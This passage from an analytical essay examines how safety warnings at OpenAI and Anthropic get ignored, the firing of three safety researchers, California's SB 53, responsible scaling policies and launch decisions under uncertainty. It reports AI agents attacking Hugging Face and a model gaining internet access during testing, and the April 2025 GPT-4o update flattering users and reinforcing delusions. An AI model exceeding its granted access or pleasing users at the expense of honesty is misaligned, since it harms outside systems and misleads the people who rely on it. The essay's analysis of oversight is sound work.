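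All three samples were volunteers. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements. Rakova and colleagues relied partly on interviewees to recommend others. Widder and colleagues note that their method cannot show how common any concern is. The studies are better at explaining how a concern gets stuck than at estimating how often it does. A newer survey offers numbers but less detail. Researchers in Oslo reported in January 2026 that more than half of 421 software developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). A developer may regret a project without having raised a concern about it, so the figure doesn't measure how often any channel fails.

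### Do the findings hold at frontier developers?

AI risk was not a taboo subject at OpenAI, at least until the autumn of 2026, so the finding about taboo applies poorly there. Safety researchers had paid posts and a formal route to the chief executive, and some criticised the company in public. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by TheZvi, reproduces a post in which Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The findings about the pressure of launch dates and the value of knowing the right people do seem to apply.

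Two employees e-mailed top executives some months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next. They worried that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees say no extra security measures followed. The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is better documented than most anonymous testimony, but the reporters may not have seen everything the executives wrote or did in response. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company has internal channels for reporting safety issues. The article contains no comment from him on the two e-mails.

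The employees' warning got through on the first attempt, so a hotline would not have helped. If the account is right, people with authority knew they could monitor more closely and deliberately chose to keep to the schedule instead. The e-mails alone can't show whether closer monitoring would have prevented the attack.

Warnings about OpenAI's security against spies and thieves took much longer to have an effect. Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article republished by NDTV, that staff had been raising them with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Its five sources said employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technology fairly easily. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a memo about the danger of Chinese infiltration and shared it with some board members after an outsider had broken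 into OpenAI and taken details of its GPT-4 model. Some staff came away from conversations about security believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

OpenAI's spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. The company also said it keeps its most sensitive work under strict access controls and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security. That was a large response, but it came only after the Hugging Face attack, which is similar to what Rakova's interviewees said about companies acting only under outside pressure. The article appeared after federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge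 of planting a recording device in a conference room, so hindsight may have affected what the five sources remembered.

People outside the company have had similar trouble. In September 2026, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. His team used OpenAI's official programme for such reports, and nothing happened. Wardle then contacted friends at the company and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security. They responded, the report reached the right engineers, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Without contacts at OpenAI, Wardle would have had only the official programme.

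The security company Hacktron got a harsher response in July, when it told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Pusateri says OpenAI acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers reported, which contradicts Wardle's account of his first attempt.

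Some concerns did lead to action. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of researchers' security worries. Like the crane engineer's employer, the company had recently had an accident, and people there were still thinking about it. Reporters also hear far more about warnings that failed than about ones that managers dealt with promptly. The OpenAI cases are therefore good evidence that a warning can fail even after it reaches senior leaders, but not of how often this happens. Comparable detail about Anthropic and Google DeepMind is scarcer, which doesn't prove that their channels work better.

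### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several developers to agree to keep their models' chain of thought readable. The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem, and people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

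The dismissals grew out of a search for the source of a leak. On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings, according to Hindustan Times.

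In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking anything to The Information. They write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They say that Korbak followed those policies as they stood, and that close contact with METR was essential to building trust. They also say that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to the letter, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruitment and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

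OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, the company's research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They added that OpenAI forgives mistakes made in good faith and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access as such. OpenAI has not said publicly what each person did because, it says, it generally keeps employment matters private.

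OpenAI's policies may have been both "clear" and "developed in real time". The company could have had firm, long-standing rules about secret model designs while still working out how staff should work with an outside investigator. In that case, the dispute depends on which rule each researcher broke, and OpenAI has withheld that information. Korbak says he was given reasons only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when.

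The public evidence doesn't establish OpenAI's motive for firing the three researchers. Its denial that it punished dissent has some support. By the researchers' own count, 394 employees had signed a petition on slowing the development of advanced AI, and OpenAI did not fire them as a group. An employer that has found real misconduct may also have good reasons not to publish the details. But all three researchers had been pressing OpenAI on subjects that were awkward for it, and it fired them on the same day without a written explanation. Balesni has wavered. He first called the grounds a pretext, and later wrote that part of him wished it had been just "a badly executed investigation", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports. The deleted messages might have cleared the researchers or incriminated them. Korbak calls automatic deletion a basic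 security practice in Silicon Valley, but it also means that neither side can show what the chats contained.

Whatever the company's motive, colleagues who cannot tell which act got the three researchers fired have reason to avoid anything resembling what they did, including conversations with auditors that the company wants them to have. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable. Staff may also remember that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

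### Why unwritten rules are both useful and dangerous

Unwritten norms let people act before anyone has drafted a policy. Suppose auditors ask Marlow's developer for a log the week after an incident. An engineer who knows that the company shares such records can send it within minutes. If lawyers had to approve each file, the auditors would wait for days and might start to suspect that the company was hiding something. A rule written in a hurry could also be wrong for a new situation.

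The permission is weak because it exists only in people's memories. The engineer's manager told her in August to give the auditors whatever they needed. In September, after a leak, a security officer asks why she sent the log, and she has nothing to show him. The manager may have moved to another team or may remember the conversation differently. Everyone benefited from the speed, but only the engineer is at risk if the company later decides the norm was different. Ali and colleagues found a similar pattern among ethics workers, who took on personal risks because their companies had no process to absorb those risks.

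A written rule can be short. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that METR's staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems, and it told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. An employee can check a message against that list before sending it. The rule's value will depend on how Anthropic treats the first person who misreads it. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. KJZZ reports that OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. In the meantime, a two-line e-mail from a manager, saying whom an engineer may talk to, about what, and on which app, would give the engineer most of the same protection.

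### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first American law written to protect whistleblowers at the most advanced AI developers. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains what the law adds to the state's general employment law.

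Any employee may now report a suspected breach of SB 53, such as misleading statements about the company's safety framework or a failure to report a serious incident. Protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law is narrower. It covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law does not make clear how many people that includes. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it must come about in one of a few listed ways, such as an AI system escaping human control. LawAI worries that few employees could judge this with confidence, and notes that New York's general whistleblower law protects warnings about significant harm to even one person.

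Marlow's tester could report the gap in overnight monitoring as a breach if her company's published framework promised that monitoring. Otherwise, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the gap created a catastrophic danger.

SB 53 protects disclosures to California's attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR. The law would therefore give little direct protection to an employee whose employer objects to how they talked to an outside auditor, although a concern they had earlier raised with a manager might qualify.

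Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and inform the board every quarter. This comes close to the second route in the calculation above, since reports reach the directors without relying on every manager in between. The law requires employers to give staff written notice of their rights each year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025).

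The penalties for retaliation under SB 53 are weak. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The greater deterrent is a lawsuit, in which the employee can seek damages and a court order, and part of the burden of proof shifts to the employer. Contractors generally have no protection, even though developers often hire them to test models. Employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but to claim protection from retaliation they need "reasonable cause" for the report, which is a stricter test. An employee who reports an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

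Staff can also report concerns abroad, to the EU's AI Office, which has opened its own whistleblowing channel. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* cites a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative in which every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, but they are also the people a whistleblower law most needs to reach. According to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, California's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports from January 2027. These should give a first indication of whether anyone uses SB 53.

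## What does safety compete with, and how is the contest settled?

A warning that reaches an executive still competes with the company's other business. When two OpenAI employees brought up the monitoring of tests, they heard about release dates instead. Safety work also competes with products for computing power and engineers, and with the fear of falling behind rivals. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

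### Release dates

A release date has an advantage over a safety concern because the date is definite. Marlow's sales staff have told customers to expect the model on 15 September, and everyone will know if it is late. It is uncertain what another week of testing would find or whom it would protect.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express reported that in three and a half years at the company he had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes is needed.

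Robinson mainly criticizes "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge. He thinks the time for trial and error is over and wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. Mint quotes him attributing the approach to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He asks AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, and he wants it done before anyone builds significantly more capable systems.

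A company that fixes problems as they emerge has to accept that some will occur. This was tolerable when a failure meant a bad answer that the user could ignore, but an agent with access to other firms' computers can do damage before anyone repairs the fault. Whether total harm grows with capability also depends on how often failures happen. If each new model fails half as often as the last but does three times as much damage when it fails, expected harm rises by half, whereas it falls by a quarter if the model fails only a quarter as often. Nobody has good figures for either trend, so Robinson's case rests on a judgement that the worst failures are becoming too serious for companies to rely on learning from them.

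OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more external evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch problems earlier in training. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it, which partly supports its reply. But it halted training in September only after a model had gained internet access, and Robinson objects to that order of events.

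The case for learning from limited releases is that the alternatives are weak. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that in May 2024 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Research can also take too long. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about the biological risks from its models, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

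If Marlow's developer gave the model to fifty customers for a month, with a cap on what its agents could spend, it would learn things it couldn't learn in a laboratory. This approach works when a failure is small and reversible, like a wrong refund, but not when a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single failure might be catastrophic. The aviation industry, one of Robinson's examples, learned a great deal from crashes, but regulators also require manufacturers to show that a new airliner is safe before it carries paying passengers. The disagreement is mostly about how much a company should have to show before the first customer gets access, and the answer should depend on the worst thing that customer could do with the model.

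### Computing power

Safety researchers run their experiments on the same scarce chips that train the next model and serve paying customers. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team.

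Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to a fifth. OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win an argument over compute, and he played no role in directing the team after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. One source disagreed about the timing, saying the shortages had existed from the start.

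Leike's public account is similar. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Kahn also quotes him as saying in the same series of posts that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work.

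In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, described in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew, they reported that the team got about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment in 2024, and it doesn't appear to have publicly addressed the New Yorker's figure.

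How far 1–2% falls short depends on what OpenAI's promise meant, which one of Kahn's sources said the team was never told. If it meant 20% in each of the four years, the team got at most a tenth of that. If it meant 5% a year, the team got between a fifth and two-fifths. The source also imagined a reading under which OpenAI could give "1% or 2% for the first three years" and most of the total in the fourth. On that reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team, but the team could no longer receive the rest. These comparisons assume that the promised and actual percentages refer to the same total, which is uncertain.

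If the sources are right, each refusal was deliberate, and the executives may have had a good reason each time, such as a product that needed the chips that week. By refusing one request at a time, they could break the promise without ever meeting to decide whether to keep it. A promise of a stated number of chips each quarter, with a director required to approve any shortfall, would have forced somebody to make that decision.

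### Staff time

The engineers who can secure a company's systems are often the ones who build its products. According to a Reuters article reprinted by NDTV, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August 2026. He could reassign them himself, whereas a head of security would have had to ask him for them. Reuters' unnamed source did not say how many engineers moved or how long they would stay. OpenAI has since announced its "next internal security sprint", and a sprint is a temporary effort.

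Safety tasks also compete with each other. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment of its models every three months. In 2024 it changed the interval to six months, or sooner if a model's effective computing power quadrupled, because frequent tests left teams too little time for thorough tests or better methods. The reason is sensible, though a company with more evaluators might have managed both. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would prevent product managers from reassigning safety staff when a launch ran late.

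### Revenue and share listings

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to sell shares to the public, and Reuters observed that extra security could slow their work and possibly complicate those plans. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. This is one former employee's opinion, and OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. There is little public evidence that revenue decided any particular safety question, partly because executives seldom write such reasons down.

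A planned stock market listing could make a company more or less cautious about safety. Investors pay for growth, so the company has a reason not to postpone a major product just before it sells shares. But it must also tell those investors about serious risks, and an accident in the month before the sale could cost it far more than a late launch.

Money can also affect what employees say. Kahn reported in 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back shares from former staff who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was correcting its paperwork. Anthropic now promises in its policy that no such agreement will stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Even without such a clause, an employee who owns shares loses money if a warning lowers the share price.

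Companies have adopted cheap safeguards more readily than expensive ones. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections it calls ASL-3, which include software that screens conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says it introduced them alone and at reasonable cost. It expected the next levels of protection to be much harder to reach, and it changed its policy before reaching them.

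### Rivals and the promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. Williams and Freund describe how the exceptions to this commitment grew. The first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

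Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams in fields important to international security.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
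- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

A close race with even one careless competitor meets neither condition. If one rival adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

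Anthropic kept its existing protections and added two kinds of publication. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding public goals. In April 2026 the company added that it might pause in other circumstances. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Anthropic could meet that commitment by considering a pause and deciding against it.

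Anthropic's main reason for the change is that total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

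The Anthropic announcement gives further reasons. The company had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Some protections may also be beyond any single company. RAND, an American research institute, judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Williams and Freund describe another justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced an expensive pause.

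The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that it is better to abandon a promise openly than to break it quietly, but he complains that people had relied on Anthropic's promise. He quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant that the policy stated the limits clearly, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that the company should answer for having made the promise.

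Thezvi fears that Anthropic will use its rivals' behaviour to excuse almost any release. He has promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever makes a long and costly pause. Williams and Freund viewed the policy negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it, mainly because they think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports make the company more transparent. They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken their own without publishing more in return. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review only in narrow circumstances.

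The new policy is probably a more accurate guide to what Anthropic will do, but it is also easier to satisfy. Releasing a model without the required safeguards would have visibly breached the old policy. Now the company can publish a report admitting that the risk is high, release the model, and still comply with its policy.

### Does a careful company need to stay at the frontier?

The change reflects a belief that a safety-minded company does more good by staying among the leaders than by stopping. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". A company that fell behind would lose the chance to study the most capable models, and governments and competitors might stop listening to it.

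Anthropic has had some influence of this kind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and California, New York and the EU later began to require them. But this influence began in 2023, when OpenAI had the strongest model, which suggests that a company can be influential from close behind the leader. A careful company in the lead may also make its rivals hurry. Thezvi writes that many people, himself included, had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. He says it later did, and then maintained that it had never promised not to.

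The strength of Anthropic's argument also depends on the length of the pause. OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models in September 2026 and held back a finished model, but still released a new one in November. This one case suggests that a leading developer can lose some weeks and stay competitive. Anthropic's argument is much stronger when applied to stopping for years while others continue.

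Even the worst developer can argue that its rivals are worse. The argument would be more convincing from a company that had said in advance when it would stop regardless of what its rivals did. Thezvi reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says he has written down the circumstances in which he would favour stopping alone. If Anthropic published a list like that, outsiders could check its later decisions against it.

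### Small steps toward the edge

Most of these contests are settled gradually rather than in one dramatic choice. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a 1997 article by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, models how organisations drift toward accidents. It represents everyday practice as a point that moves within three boundaries. If the point crosses the first, the organisation goes bankrupt. If it crosses the second, staff have more work than they can bear, and if it crosses the third, accidents happen.

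Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff look for easier ways of working to avoid an excessive workload. Both pressures tend to move practice closer to the point where accidents happen. People feel the costs and the workload every day, but they usually can't see how close an accident is until they have one. Safety campaigns counteract these pressures for as long as the campaigns last.

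Marlow's evaluators might drop a test that has never found a fault. For the next update, they might reuse some old results because the model has barely changed. Then they might stop paying someone to watch the test agents at night, because nothing has ever happened then. Each step saves time, and the one before it did no harm. No one proposed running unsafe tests, but after the third step nobody would notice an agent misbehaving at 2 a.m.

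Some of the changes Anthropic lists in its policy are steps of this sort. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between assessments. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the ASL-3 security standard had to cover. It explained that the main danger at that level was many people misusing the model, not theft by a few employees. In July 2026 it stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees, citing sensitive information and the company's growth. The reasons are plausible, and a reader who saw only one of the changes would probably accept it.

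But Anthropic also tightened its policy in April 2026, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. And version 3.0 was a large step, which Anthropic announced publicly and argued for at length. Rasmussen's model fits parts of this history better than the whole. The model also gives no way to measure how far an organisation is from the third boundary, so after an accident almost any series of changes can look like drift. It is more useful as a warning about what to check. At OpenAI, one could check whether the engineers who moved to security in August 2026 are still there a year later, when memories of the attack have faded and the next launch is short of staff.

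### When waiting pays for society but not for the company

A company can launch too early even if its executives understand the risk perfectly. Suppose that delaying Marlow would cost its developer $100 million and have a 10% chance of preventing an accident that would do $2 billion of harm. The expected benefit of the delay is $200 million, so society gains by waiting. But if the developer would bear only a fifth of the harm, and others the rest, its own expected benefit is $40 million. That is less than the delay would cost it, so it launches.

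With these invented figures, society gains from waiting if the delay has more than a 5% chance of preventing the accident, but the company gains only if the chance is above 25%. If the chance is between 5% and 25%, better information about the risk would not change the company's decision.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives several reasons why a firm may take too little care. It cannot pay more than it owns, so harm beyond that point costs it nothing extra. It may expect the government to rescue it. Competition for market share can distort its spending on safety, and overconfident founders may underestimate the chance of an accident. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the carefully designed insurance requirement he favours. But his point about limited assets is standard economics, and it matters most for the worst accidents.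 A developer with $50 billion could pay for all of a $2 billion accident if a court ordered it to, but for only 2.5% of a $2 trillion one.

The calculation leaves out several things that could make the company wait. Customers might leave after an accident. If that would cost the developer another $700 million, its expected benefit from the delay rises from $40 million to $110 million, which is enough to make waiting worthwhile. However, concern for reputation protects strangers less than customers, and Trout notes that a disaster could damage the reputation of the whole industry, so the company responsible would bear only part of the damage. Stricter liability could also make the developer wait, even if it lost no customers, provided it had to bear more than half of the harm. Staff may also resign, as Leike and Robinson did, and a company that loses its best safety researchers will find the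 next accident harder to prevent.

The $100 million is also a poor measure of what society loses by the delay. Some of the lost sales would go to other developers, which is no loss to society as a whole, but customers might have got more value from Marlow than they would have paid for it.

A competitor's plans can change which choice is better. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, delaying Marlow may have only a 2% chance of preventing the accident. The expected benefit of delay to society then falls to $40 million, less than the $100 million it would cost the company, so launching is better for everyone. Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 has the same form, and it is valid if the company is right about its competitors. But a company that makes this estimate has a financial reason to expect the worst of its competitors, since in Marlow's case doing so saves $100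 million.

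## How is a launch decided when the evidence is mixed?

A developer can get a launch wrong by releasing a model that does harm or by holding back one that would have been safe. People usually notice the first mistake because somebody gets hurt. The second is harder to see, since a small firm that could have used the model to repair its software will never know what it missed. More testing can reduce both errors, but the results for a new model are often still unclear at the launch meeting, and the people there have to decide how to handle the uncertainty.

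### Who has to prove what?

One rule is to release a model unless someone has shown that it is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the people who object. The opposite rule is to hold a model back until someone has ruled out the danger, which puts the burden on the people who want to launch. Both rules lead to the same decision when the test results are clear, but when the results are unclear, the first leads to a launch and the second to a delay.

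Suppose a developer tests 100 models over the years, of which 20 are dangerous, and gets these (invented) results:

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly bad | 8 | 2 |
| Unclear | 10 | 24 |
| Clearly good | 2 | 54 |

If the developer releases every model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, it holds back only those with clearly bad results. It releases 12 dangerous models and holds back 2 safe ones. If it insists on ruling out danger, it releases only the models with clearly good results, which include 2 dangerous ones, and holds back 26 safe models. The stricter rule prevents 10 harmful releases but causes 24 needless delays, so it is better if a harmful release does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a needless delay. A chatbot update that might make the prose clumsier probably falls below that threshold, while a model that could help someone start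 an epidemic exceeds it many times over.

The developer can also release an unclear model with restrictions. Suppose restrictions prevent 80% of the harm from a dangerous model, and restricting a safe model is 30% as bad as delaying it. For the unclear models in the table, a restricted release is then better than either alternative if a harmful release is between 0.9 and 8.4 times as bad as a needless delay. Above that range, where the potential harm is most severe, the developer should hold the models back, because even a fifth of the harm is too much.

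The burden of proof can also differ between whether the model could do serious harm and whether the safeguards would prevent it. A company may assume that its model is dangerous unless the evidence shows otherwise, yet assume that its safeguards work without equally strong evidence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

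Several signals determine the rewards that shape such a model in post-training. They measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, a model's tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or their own good. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

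Before the launch, most of OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour gave good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether the model would help malicious people. But some of the experts who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly bothered by its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch review.

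The company then considered whether to withhold the update because of the experts' impressions alone. It decided to launch because the users who had tried the update liked it, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

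User ratings were poor evidence here because the fault was that the model pleased people too much. Suppose that one update in ten is sycophantic, and that users like 90% of the sycophantic updates and 80% of the others. Good ratings then raise the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 11%. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 15% of the others. If they feel uneasy about this one too, the chance rises from 11% to 33%, so a vague remark from a few testers would be much stronger evidence than the user ratings.

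The real figures may make the testers look less reliable. OpenAI has not said how often they feel uneasy before a launch that goes well, and if they always do, their unease is not evidence of a problem. Still, waiting would have done little harm, because customers already had a working version of GPT-4o.

It is hard to say how much harm the update did. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a blog post from the time, cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. According to the post, the update made this existing problem much worse, but its author did not know how common such cases were. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the episode followed a later article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". These stories suggest that sycophancy can do more than annoy people, but they don't show how much of the harm came from the few days in April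 and how much from ChatGPT's behaviour in the months around them.

OpenAI had previously used its tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not usually stop a launch. It then committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence of a problem was someone's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch review and sometimes have volunteers try new versions before launch.

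### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI withdrew its update, Anthropic was unsure about a much more serious danger. Its policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Until then, it had released every model under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests about biological, chemical and similar weapons, and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required protection against sophisticated attackers, but not those working for a state.

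Anthropic had to apply the stronger ASL-3 protections if a model had reached a danger threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anyone who wanted to launch a model without these protections had to show that it was well below the threshold, even if nobody had proved it dangerous.

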